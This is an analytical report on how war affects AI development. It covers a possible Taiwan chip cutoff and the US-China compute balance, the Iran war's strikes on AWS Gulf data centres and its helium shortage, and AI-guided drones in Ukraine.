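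The length of the cutoff is the most uncertain number in the calculation because estimates of the recovery time vary so widely. The online essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other chipmakers would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which the world's output of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

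Chips also wear out. Normally this has little effect because new deliveries far exceed the losses. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's older chips usually make up less than half of its total installed computing power about four years after their launch, mostly because newer chips are much more powerful. In a cutoff, owners would have to keep using their old chips. As an illustration, if a tenth of them failed each year, two years of failures would cancel more than a third of the computing power added during a 90 per cent cutoff. Owners could slow the losses by running their machines less hard, but they would get less work from them.

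A recession would instead reduce companies' demand for chips. Bloomberg Economics, in the report that Insurance Journal republished, expects a war over Taiwan to hit the world economy harder than the Covid-19 pandemic or the 2007–09 financial crisis. Technology companies might then be unable to pay for the chips they could still get, and the recession could outlast the war. But companies short of money might rent AI laboratories the processors they could no longer afford to keep busy.

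Frontier laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute. Five large technology companies owned an estimated 71 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and they use much of it for advertising, search and their cloud customers. If a cutoff stopped the total from growing, a laboratory could still grow by taking a larger share, either by outbidding others or because a government ordered it. OpenAI was already increasing its share in peacetime. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole. At that pace, doubling its share of a fixed total would give it six months of normal growth. It could do this once or twice, but not indefinitely.

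The largest training runs have even more room to grow, at least for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, roughly twice as fast as the stock grows now. Laboratories have managed this partly by putting more chips into each run. Bigger sites have helped, and Epoch AI reports that the computing power of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A cutoff would stop the construction of larger sites, but a laboratory could still use more of its existing chips for training and fewer for serving customers.

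Better software would shorten the delay by getting more out of the same chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that decline comes from better chips, but much of it comes from better methods, which a laboratory can improve without new chips. AI now does part of the work of improving them. The value of the coding agents that OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

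But the agents need processors too, and twelve monthly doublings would be a 4,000-fold increase, which no fixed stock of chips could support for long. Laboratories would have to divide their chips among researchers' agents, experiments, training runs and paying customers. Software progress would probably continue at first, and might speed up as companies focused on efficiency, then slow as experiments had to wait for chips. If so, a short cutoff would delay AI by somewhat less than the compute delay in the table, and a long one by closer to the full amount.

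### Whether the United States or China would lose more

A chip cutoff would probably hurt China's economy more than that of the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* used input-output tables, which track the flow of goods between industries, to model both a Taiwan shock and a break in trade between the two countries. It found China 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the United States. Earlier estimates by Bloomberg Economics and the American chip industry also gave China the larger loss. But these estimates include the foreign chips that China's factories put into phones, cars and appliances, so they are little guide to the effect on its AI laboratories.

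Since 2022 the United States has received 72 per cent of the world's AI compute and China about 10 per cent, including the chips China makes itself. If a war stopped all deliveries to both countries, the United States would keep its existing lead in AI compute, about seven to one, for as long as the stoppage lasted.

Both sides would still get some chips, however, and here China has an advantage. The telecoms company Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, and SMIC makes most of the newest ones on the mainland. A war would probably disrupt that production much less than Taiwan's, unless the United States bombed the fabs, which would risk a nuclear war. But this production is small. Epoch AI expects the chips Huawei produces in 2026 to have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, a chip from 2022, and Nvidia's to have that of 23 million.

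If Nvidia lost 90 per cent of its output, it would still make about 2.3 million H100 equivalents a year, more than twice as many as Huawei. It would have to lose 96 per cent for Huawei to catch up. That is possible in 2027, before the Arizona packaging plants open, and China would then add more compute than the United States for a time.

A chip cutoff would take years to change the overall balance. If American buyers took 72 per cent of Nvidia's 2026 output, they would get nearly 17 million H100 equivalents, or about 19 years of Huawei's output at its present rate. If Huawei doubled its output every year from 2027, it would still need more than three years to make that many.

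Huawei probably could not grow that fast, because its supply of memory is limited. It plans to make about 1.5 million AI chips this year, and Epoch AI estimates that roughly a third of them depend on high-bandwidth memory from abroad, which Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. Epoch AI assumes the stockpile will run out in 2026. With Chinese-made memory alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. A war that began in 2027 would therefore do little further harm to Huawei's chip production.

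China would also lose its imports. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought 660,000 H100 equivalents into the country by the end of 2025, roughly a third of its total compute, although the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The online essay argues that in a war the United States would almost certainly stop selling chips to China and crack down on smuggling, which could preserve much of the American advantage. The essay presents this outcome as uncertain and dependent on how quickly American production grows compared with Chinese production.

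The Council on Foreign Relations sees more danger for the United States, arguing that competition over AI has made Taiwan more important to Washington but changed little for Beijing, which wanted the island long before chips mattered. Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. Such a rule would further reduce what China stands to lose.

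These views conflict less than they seem to, because they use different standards of comparison. Compared with today, a cutoff would still leave the United States well ahead in compute. Compared with continued peace, it would help China by stopping the American lead from growing. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall as a share of Nvidia's between now and 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory.

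The American lead in models is shorter than most of the delays in the table. But Chinese laboratories would face the cutoff too, with about a seventh as much compute. They would overtake American laboratories only if they kept finding ways to match them with much less compute, or if something that did not affect China, such as attacks on American data centres, delayed the American side.

Decisions made before a war could change the balance more than the fighting. Another Council on Foreign Relations article calculates that if the United States let China buy three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could make domestically until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would still be running when the cutoff came. Sales on that scale would also give Beijing more to lose from stopping the trade.

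A settlement could matter as much, for example if China blockaded Taiwan or seized some of its outlying islands and then bargained. The online essay suggests that Washington might agree to loosen its export controls, or even to give China access to TSMC's or ASML's technology, especially if American leaders did not yet see AI as decisive. Of the outcomes the essay considers, this one would help Chinese AI the most, and China wouldn't need to capture a working fab.

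*Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability*, from the American research institute RAND, comes to a similar view of the two countries' bargaining positions. In a RAND exercise, officials from the US government and Congress and people from industries that use chips found no good short-term response to the loss of Taiwan's chips. RAND concluded that the countries best able to withstand the disruption are in the stronger position, and that this advantage could help deter China if the United States and its allies had it. Spare capacity and stockpiles would thus be worth having even if no war came.

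### How AI forecasters treat a war

Some forecasts of when AI will reach particular levels of ability explicitly account for war. The clearest example is *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), which defines transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list ten conditions that must all be met for this to happen by 2043, estimate the chance of each assuming the earlier ones have been met, and multiply these to get 0.4 per cent.

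"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" includes, as one factor in its estimate, a 70 per cent chance that war does not derail AI development. It cites China's stated aim of taking Taiwan and its military preparations, and argues that even if an invasion did not start a wider war, the resulting sanctions would shut down most of the world's AI chip production. It also predicts that the risk of war will rise as AGI comes closer, because states that are falling behind would have more reason to attack.

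But the war factor contributes little to the low estimate. Without it, the estimate would be just under 0.6 per cent. Without the factors for regulation, deliberate slowdowns, pandemics and economic depressions as well, it would still be only about 1 per cent. The technical factors contribute most, especially the 16 per cent chance that an AGI will cost less than $25 an hour to run.

The usual objection to estimates of this kind is that anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders concede that a framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but they argue that each step is necessary and that they allowed for the steps depending on one another. For example, they assume that a world close to AGI would build chip factories far faster than the world does today. Their estimates for software already look too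 low, now that AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

A war derails AGI by 2043 only if it delays AGI past that year. By the arithmetic above, a war in the late 2020s would set compute growth back by a year or two, or perhaps three or four if it destroyed the fabs, so it would derail AGI by 2043 only if AGI was otherwise due around 2040 or later. A 30 per cent chance of derailment makes sense if recovery takes more than a decade, as in the most pessimistic estimates, or if the war happens late, but it is too high for a two-year blockade in 2028.

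In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, Chinese leaders consider invading or blockading Taiwan, but only because the United States has pulled ahead in compute. The online essay objects to the assumption, which it finds in most AI forecasts, that a war over Taiwan would be about AI. China has other reasons to act. Xi, now in his seventies, would like to achieve unification in his lifetime, and slower growth and an ageing population may persuade Beijing that its best chance is in the next few years. A war could therefore come before either government had thought seriously about advanced AI.

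The essay's argument is weaker now than when it was written. It depends on advanced AI being some way off, and the essay says that people who confidently expect superintelligence before 2030 should give it less weight. Trump and Xi have also since discussed the risks of AI in person, so it would be hard to claim that leaders who began a war now had ignored AI. But the essay's advice to forecasters still seems sound. They can leave wars out of their models if they say so and give a rough idea of how likely a war is. The essay notes that the AI Futures Project's overall forecasts do not mention a conflict.

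### The odds of a war over Taiwan

The essay quotes odds from Manifold, where people bet play money on future events. Bettors gave a 22 per cent chance of an invasion of Taiwan by the end of 2027 and a 37 per cent chance before 2030. The author thought the first figure was a little high and had bet against it. These markets appear not to count blockades, and other markets gave higher odds of a more limited conflict.

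The odds date from the first half of 2026 at the latest, before the Shenzhen summit and November's unannounced exercises. They imply a risk of about 10 per cent a year in 2028 and 2029. At that rate from today, the chance of an invasion would be about 11 per cent by the end of 2027 and 28 per cent before 2030. Even these figures may be too high, given what the American intelligence agencies concluded about 2027. Bloomberg Economics also wrote in February that war did not appear imminent, and people betting play money lose nothing of value by exaggerating a dramatic risk.

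Suppose there is a 28 per cent chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030, and that an invasion would cut off 90 per cent of new AI chips for two years. The average delay to compute is then only about five months, so a forecaster who ignored the risk would usually make a small error when averaged over all possible futures. But most futures would have no delay and the rest would have one of a year and a half or longer, and a single date for advanced AI hides this difference.

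## What the wars in Iran and Ukraine did to chip supplies and data centres

Two recent wars have disrupted supplies that AI depends on. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off much of the world's purified neon, a gas that chip factories use. The war in Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, knocked out Amazon data centres in the Gulf and took about a third of the world's helium off the market. AI investment kept growing during both wars.

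The Iran war started with joint American and Israeli strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases, and it closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that aimed to end the war. Talks have since stalled, and the two sides still exchange strikes, though less intensely than in the spring, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war* reports that on 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until seven Iranian conditions were met in full. Trump says he doesn't need a deal, because an American naval blockade of Iranian ports is enough.

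Estimates of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz differ widely. Ship-tracking data showed 5.4 crossings a day at the end of November, down from 84.8 before the war, according to International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone*. But the US military says it has protected more than 4,000 merchant ships crossing the strait in recent months. The tracking data include only ships that broadcast their position, and many captains probably switch their transmitters off. Oil exports from the region had nearly recovered by October, partly through pipelines that avoid the strait, before attacks on shipping increased again in November. Qatar's helium supply has not recovered in the same way.

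### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

In early March, Iranian drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, which rents out processors and storage. A nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The blasts damaged the buildings and cut their power, and in some places the water used to put out fires did further harm, according to FOX LA's *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry's vulnerability*. Some banks in the region lost services.

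AWS groups its data centres into "availability zones", each with one or more buildings, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. This protects against a fire or a power cut, but not against a war in which several zones fail within weeks of each other. The first Bahrain zone went down in March and a second in April, which took the whole region offline. In the UAE, strikes damaged two of the three zones, and the disruption spread to the third.

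A few drones have put an AWS cloud region out of service for most of a year. On 15 September AWS said it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of the three UAE zones, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026). Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere, as AWS had advised after the first strikes. The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reports that the company is replacing equipment in the UAE and does not plan another update on Bahrain until early 2027.

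It is not clear whether Iran chose the first buildings because they belonged to Amazon, but its later threats were more clearly aimed at technology companies. In late March the Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies that they might attack, including American technology firms and G42, the UAE's main AI company. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments and funds not to give money, land or energy to AI companies that help Iran's enemies, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). The late-November news roundup *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP* reports that Rezaei has also threatened American-owned data centres in the region if the United States strikes Iran again.

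The reported harm fell on cloud customers such as banks, not on the laboratories that build frontier AI. Amazon also had plenty of capacity elsewhere. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the company has committed $220 billion to infrastructure in 2026. An attack on one of the few sites where a laboratory trains its largest models would probably cause more delay, because so much of the laboratory's computing power is there.

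### Gulf plans for AI

Before the war, the Gulf was among the fastest-growing places to build data centres, thanks to cheap energy, available land and rich state investment funds. G42 is leading the region's biggest project, a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. One gigawatt of that is Stargate UAE, a joint project with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. An executive at a state-owned AI company says in El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* that work there "never stopped", and the first 200 megawatts are almost ready.

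Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising its plan for the rest of the campus, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The options, none of them final, include scattering the data centres around the country, putting some underground and building others to withstand blasts. Scattered sites would be harder to destroy in one attack, but they would need more power lines and air defences and would be harder to use together for one large training run.

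OpenAI's commitment is less firm than its name on the project suggests. Its expected share is a fifth of the complex, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, but OpenAI had still not signed a lease by mid-September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). The war may be one reason, but large tenants often negotiate for a long time in peacetime too. OpenAI has not pulled back from the country in other ways. On 2 November it announced a partnership with G42 and the state oil company ADNOC to use its models in oil production, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That deal brings in revenue without putting any of OpenAI's processors within range of Iranian drones, so it is weak evidence of how the company views the physical risk.

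Elsewhere in the Gulf, construction on more than $100 billion of AI projects has generally continued. Insurance costs have risen sharply, and the closure of Hormuz has held up some deliveries, though the worldwide rush to build data centres has also caused some of the delays. Tahir Gok, a consultant on the region's digital infrastructure, told EnterpriseAM that at the start of the year he would have put the Middle East a couple of steps ahead of Europe in growth, but he now thinks investors need to wait and see. Companies in Egypt, which is farther from Iran, have committed $400 million to compete for the business.

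The strikes did not stop the American government from giving the UAE much easier access to advanced chips in July, four months after the drones hit Amazon. G42 and its subsidiary Core42 can buy the chips without a licence until 6 April 2027, and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, need no licence for their projects in the country, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). After that date, G42 and Core42 must either have become American companies, under a test that the rule does not define, or apply for an official ruling. Over the next few months, that deadline may matter as much to the UAE's plans as Iranian drones do.

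The war could also affect AI through Gulf investment. MGX, an Abu Dhabi fund, co-led a $30 billion investment in Anthropic in February and has backed OpenAI and xAI. Qatar's sovereign fund has also invested in Anthropic. Qatar expects to lose about $20 billion a year in revenue because of damage to its gas plants. So far there is no sign that either fund has cut its spending on AI.

### Why helium matters to chip factories

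Chip factories use helium to carry heat away from wafers and from ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. They also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through tiny holes, and to carry reactive gases when depositing thin films. In Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*, Luke James writes that helium has no workable substitute in any of these uses. Neon might work for cooling, but it could cost 10,000 times as much, a Penn State physicist estimates in Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026).

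Gas companies collect helium as a by-product of natural gas. In 2025 Qatar produced about 63 million of the world's 190 million cubic metres, with nearly all of Qatar's output coming from one industrial complex, Ras Laffan. Suppliers ship helium as a liquid at about −269°C. Even in specially insulated containers it slowly warms and escapes, so suppliers try to deliver it within 45 days, and large stockpiles are difficult to keep. When the Strait of Hormuz closed, about 200 of these containers were stuck near it.

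The helium shortage has two causes, one of which would take much longer to fix than the other. Iranian missiles hit Ras Laffan on 18 and 19 March, and QatarEnergy, the state company, said repairs to the damaged gas plants would take three to five years. But it put the resulting loss at only about 14 per cent of Qatar's helium exports, according to The Peninsula's *Missile attacks cause estimated loss of $20 billion in annual revenue* (2026). Qatar makes a third of the world's helium, so that is less than 5 per cent of world supply. The rest of Qatar's output, more than a quarter of world supply, is missing because the company stopped production in early March and ships could not safely leave the Gulf.

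Phil Kornbluth, a helium consultant, told Marketplace that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened (*Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'*, 2026). That seems too optimistic about the first few weeks, because an idle plant takes time to restart and the head of QatarEnergy has said that the fighting must stop first. But Kornbluth is right that most of the lost supply does not depend on the long repairs.

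### How chipmakers got through the helium shortage

Taiwan was badly exposed because its chipmakers relied heavily on Qatar. In 2025 they got nearly 88 per cent of their imported rare gases, which include helium, from there, up from 46 per cent four years earlier, according to *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026). South Korea bought 64.7 per cent of its helium from Qatar. In the spring, some analysts were estimating how many weeks fabs had before they ran out of helium.

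Chipmakers have not run out of helium, and the first reason is that they had stocks. One consultant thought that chipmakers could store about six weeks' worth, while a Taiwanese researcher thought TSMC had enough for several months. In April TSMC told investors on its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it bought helium from several regions, held a safety stock and expected no near-term effect on its operations. The South Korean memory maker SK hynix gave similar assurances. Companies have an interest in calming investors, but no major fab shutdown for lack of helium has come to light since.

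Stocks gave buyers time to find new suppliers. By July Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were buying more of their helium and similar gases from the United States than from any other country (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). American helium exports have risen 70 per cent since the war began, and some suppliers are drawing on reserves in underground salt caverns, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think*. Tom's Hardware had described Ras Laffan as one of only two plants that could make helium pure enough for chips. Buyers switched quickly, which suggests that purity was less of an obstacle than this description implied.

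The chip industry could also outbid other users. It consumes about a fifth of the world's helium, so even with all of Qatar's output gone, the remaining supply is more than three times what fabs need. Spot prices have tripled, but helium is a small part of the cost of an AI processor, and suppliers tend to serve chipmakers first. Other users have gone short. CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* reports that one supplier told a University of Chicago laboratory it would get half of what it used last year, and that the laboratory has had to consider which of its research magnets to sacrifice. The shortage has also affected smaller chipmakers. Polar Semiconductor in Minnesota says that one of its three suppliers is rationing deliveries.

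Recycling seems to have helped less so far. Several Chinese firms are developing equipment that could recover up to 98 per cent of the helium that passes through it, but fabs can't install such systems everywhere in a few months. New supplies will take years. A plant in eastern Russia that was meant to meet up to a quarter of world demand is running far below capacity because of accidents and sanctions. In October the US Department of Energy put helium on its list of critical materials, which may make it easier for new American producers to get government money. The government had sold its helium reserve in 2024.

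### The neon shortage of 2022

Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already given chipmakers a similar scare. The lasers that print most circuit patterns, except the finest, use a gas mixture that is mostly neon. Reuters reported in March 2022 that two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, made about half of the world's chip-grade neon and that both had stopped work in the first weeks of the war. Much of their raw gas came from Russian steelworks.

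Neon prices rose several-fold, but no large chipmaker is known to have halted production for lack of neon. Russia's seizure of Crimea had caused a price spike eight years earlier, and many companies responded by holding larger stocks and finding other suppliers. After 2022 Chinese producers made more neon, and fabs found ways to use less and to recycle it. Neon is also easier to store than liquid helium, because it keeps in pressurised cylinders.

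The neon shortage has ended, but the helium shortage has not. Ukraine's lost neon came mainly from factories in a war zone, one of them in a city that Russia destroyed and still occupies, so buyers replaced it permanently. Most of Qatar's helium could return if the strait reopened. The industry learned little from the neon shortage about the risks to its helium supply. Kornbluth counts the present helium shortage as the fifth, yet Taiwan's chipmakers nearly doubled their reliance on Qatar between 2021 and 2025.

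### AI spending and chip output during the Iran war

TSMC's results are the best single measure of whether the Iran war slowed the production of AI chips. In April, TSMC expected its 2026 revenue to grow by more than 30 per cent in dollar terms. By October it expected about 44 per cent and had raised its investment plans (张, 2026, *台积电法说会*).

| TSMC | Reported in April 2026 | Reported in October 2026 |
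|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $35.9 billion | $46.7 billion |
| Expected revenue growth in 2026 | Above 30% | About 44% |
| Planned investment in 2026 | $52–56 billion | $60–64 billion |
| Gross margin | 66.2% | 66.4% |

TSMC's third-quarter revenue was 41.2 per cent higher than a year before, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026), and the company expects between $52.3 billion and $54.3 billion in the fourth quarter. Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* reports that it spent $40.64 billion on factories and equipment in nine months. Samsung, in heavily exposed South Korea, forecast a rise of more than 780 per cent in its third-quarter operating profit, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

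The war has cost TSMC little, judging by its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs. In April TSMC warned that higher prices for chemicals and gases might hurt its profits. Its margin has barely changed since, and the company attributes most of a small fall in the third quarter to its new 2-nanometre chips.

Revenue is an imperfect measure of output, because it also rises when a company charges more. The world's stock of AI computing power, which doesn't depend on prices, also kept growing, by 2.6-fold in the latest year Epoch AI measured. Output might have grown faster still without the war, but the effect was probably small. TSMC told investors in April that supply was tight because demand kept rising, and it was already working to get equipment sooner.

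### What the two wars can show about a war over Taiwan

Neither war damaged a leading fab. The wars caused shortages of materials that fabs could buy elsewhere, whereas AI companies that lost Taiwan's chips would have far fewer alternatives. After Qatar's helium was lost, two-thirds of world supply remained, and fabs could outbid other industries for it. A full blockade of Taiwan in 2027 would leave perhaps a tenth of new AI processors, and AI laboratories could not get enough by outbidding other industries, because most buyers of such chips are themselves AI companies.

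The helium shortage is a better guide to what would happen inside Taiwan. TSMC coped by drawing on its stocks while it switched suppliers, but a blockade would cut off all its foreign suppliers at once, including American ones. Its stocks would then limit how long the fabs could run, which for helium might be between six weeks and several months. Electricity could fail sooner. When the Iran war threatened Taiwan's imports of liquefied natural gas in April, TSMC reassured investors that the government had secured enough through at least May. It could give that assurance only because tankers could still reach the island from other countries.

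Bloomberg Economics expects a blockade of Taiwan to end well within a year, partly because outsiders would try to break it. The fighting in Hormuz gives reason to doubt that they would succeed quickly. The American navy has been escorting ships through the strait for months, yet Iran, a much weaker enemy than China, is still hitting tankers. However, Trump appears willing to live with the stalemate because oil is reaching the market by other routes, and he would be under much more pressure to act if Taiwan's chips stopped arriving.

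The strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf are probably the evidence that applies best to other wars. They show that cheap drones can close data centres for many months, and that spare sites in the same region may not help. China has far more missiles than Iran and could reach data centres in Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. The largest American training sites are much farther away, and China would have strong reasons not to attack the American mainland. Cyber attacks would carry less risk for China, but the Gulf strikes don't show how well data centres would withstand them.

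Investors' calm in 2026 is a weak basis for predicting how they would react to a war over Taiwan. Companies kept spending on data centres during the Iran war because they still expected to receive the chips to fill them.

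## How the war in Ukraine has sped up military AI

The war in Ukraine cut off neon supplies for a time, but it has affected AI more by speeding up its use in weapons. Drones cause 70 to 80 per cent of casualties on both sides, according to Shekhovtsov's *Russia’s War, Artificial Intelligence, and the Race to Delegate Killing*, though many of these drones carry no AI. Both armies are adding AI to their drones mainly because a drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is easy to stop.

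### Jamming and the software that gets round it

The pilot of a first-person-view drone steers it by watching live video from its camera. A jammer transmits on the radio frequencies that carry the pilot's commands, so the drone can no longer pick them out. In Laichter and Moroziuk's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (2026), a Ukrainian officer with the call sign Secret compares this to playing a second rapper over the first at the same speed. Some jammed drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a signal. Secret's unit switches its jammer on and off to keep drones that turn back circling until they run out of fuel.

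Software like that in Azhnyuk's drones gets round jamming by taking over once the pilot has picked a target. The distance at which it can recognise a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. The study draws on interviews with dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Jamming can still stop a pilot from finding a target in the first place, which gives both sides a reason to automate that step too.

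During this autumn's air attacks on Kyiv, Russia twice changed how it guided its drones after Ukraine jammed them. Its long-range Shahed drones, an Iranian design, first navigated by satellite. Ukraine jammed the satellite signals, which pushed about 40 per cent of the drones attacking Kyiv in early autumn off course, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to Zelensky, cited in Dima (2026), *Scutul electronic al Ucrainei, pus la încercare de noile tehnologii rusești*. Russia switched to radio control, which let operators steer the drones in flight, and its strikes on bridges and depots in October became more effective. Ukraine then began to jam the radio link as well. By 2 December the drones attacking Kyiv relied mainly on autonomous guidance, Beskrestnov said in UA.News' *Kyiv is being shelled indiscriminately using the Shahed autonomous guidance system*.

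The latest change has probably made the attacks less accurate. When jamming keeps a drone from identifying its target, some models keep searching until they run out of fuel and others strike without identifying it precisely, Beskrestnov says in Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. Rob Lee, an American military analyst, says that automatic target recognition still makes many errors, according to UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage* (2026). He expects Russia to put AI into more of its drones and cheap cruise missiles next year. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some analysts think Russia's recent daytime attacks, which are less effective than night attacks, serve to train and calibrate the new systems.

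Thomas Withington, an electronic warfare analyst, told Laichter and Moroziuk that "any advantage you get is temporary". Software may give a longer advantage than hardware. CSIS reports that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, but that encryption makes its software much harder to copy.

### What the software does and what people decide

AI performs several separate tasks in this war, including guiding drones to their targets. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer in Ukraine's National Guard calls the present stage "task-level autonomy".

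AI's largest job in the war may be sorting information. Ukraine's defence ministry says its AI systems analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). A Ukrainian network called Zvook listens for drones and cruise missiles with microphone stations that cost about $500 each, and its software usually puts a detection on the army's digital map within 12 seconds. When Russia introduces a new type of drone, Zvook's engineers need about a week to collect enough recordings to retrain the system. Another program, Griselda, transcribes intercepted Russian calls and extracts names and places. Its founder, who has a commercial interest in it, told CSIS that it removes 99 per cent of the human labour.

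People still make most decisions to strike. The defence ministry's rules forbid fully autonomous operation and require a human to verify the target, according to *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026) from UNITED24 Media, which the Ukrainian state supports. CSIS found that operators could override the automatic functions. But the software is most useful when a pilot has lost the link to the drone, and the pilot cannot override it then. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls human control an illusion because operators feel pressure to defer to a faster system.

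Both sides have also gone beyond these limits. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said that about two years ago ten Ukrainian drones flew to an area near Bakhmut without a connection to an operator and attacked what they found there, hitting two or so Russian soldiers and a truck. Nobody else has confirmed his account. A Russian drone strike that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better documented. Ukrainian investigators found that the drone had a camera but no antenna, and that drones of this type carried an Nvidia minicomputer worth a few hundred dollars, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where it selected its own point of impact. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read the code that listed what it was trained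 to attack. The Times's reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones.

A CSIS study published in March 2025 concluded that true autonomy had not yet reached the battlefield. It now has, though only in small numbers. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has since set up an investment fund that aims to bring a fully autonomous weapon to the front next year. Its investors include Alex Karp, head of the American data company Palantir, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos* (2026).

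### How much difference AI guidance makes

CSIS reports that drones hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time with AI guidance, compared with 10 to 20 per cent without it. A unit would then need one or two drones to destroy a target instead of eight or nine. Soldiers can also learn to fly AI-guided drones in 30 minutes to a day, so an army can replace lost pilots faster.

These figures come from interviews with people who make, buy or use the drones, and nobody has published an independent test. They are also not fully consistent. CSIS says that AI guidance makes a strike three to four times as likely to succeed, which is right if the old hit rate was 20 per cent. If pilots needed eight or nine drones per target, the old rate was nearer 12 per cent and the improvement about sixfold. The gain is large either way, but some of it may have come from giving the first AI-guided drones to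 better units or using them on easier targets.

The software's effect on the war depends on how many drones have it. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones in 2024, when it built about 2 million drones in total. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated that the military wanted at least half of its 2025 drone purchases to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025). If half the drones hit 75 per cent of the time and the rest 15 per cent, the average hit rate would be 45 per cent, three times the old rate.

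AI guidance spread through an industry that was growing very fast. Ukraine had seven drone manufacturers when Russia invaded in 2022 and more than 500 by June 2026, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg. Kryzhanivska reported in November that the government had set aside about €30 billion for 2026 to buy 9 million drones. The industry would probably have grown this way without AI, because Ukraine has fewer soldiers than Russia and needs cheap weapons to compensate.

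### Delta, Brave1 and the foreign companies

Ukraine's advantage in training military AI comes from Delta, the system its armed forces use to share information. Delta takes in tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day and puts enemy positions on a digital map that commanders can open on a phone or tablet. Because so many units already send their footage to one place, the defence ministry could turn it into training material.

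A group of volunteers called Avengers began training models in 2022 on footage from roadside cameras that showed Russian columns on the move. When the front settled and the columns disappeared, those models became much less useful and the team had to start again with drone video. It wrote common rules for labelling images and set aside test images, including tanks under camouflage or anti-drone nets, to check that its models had not just memorised the training pictures.

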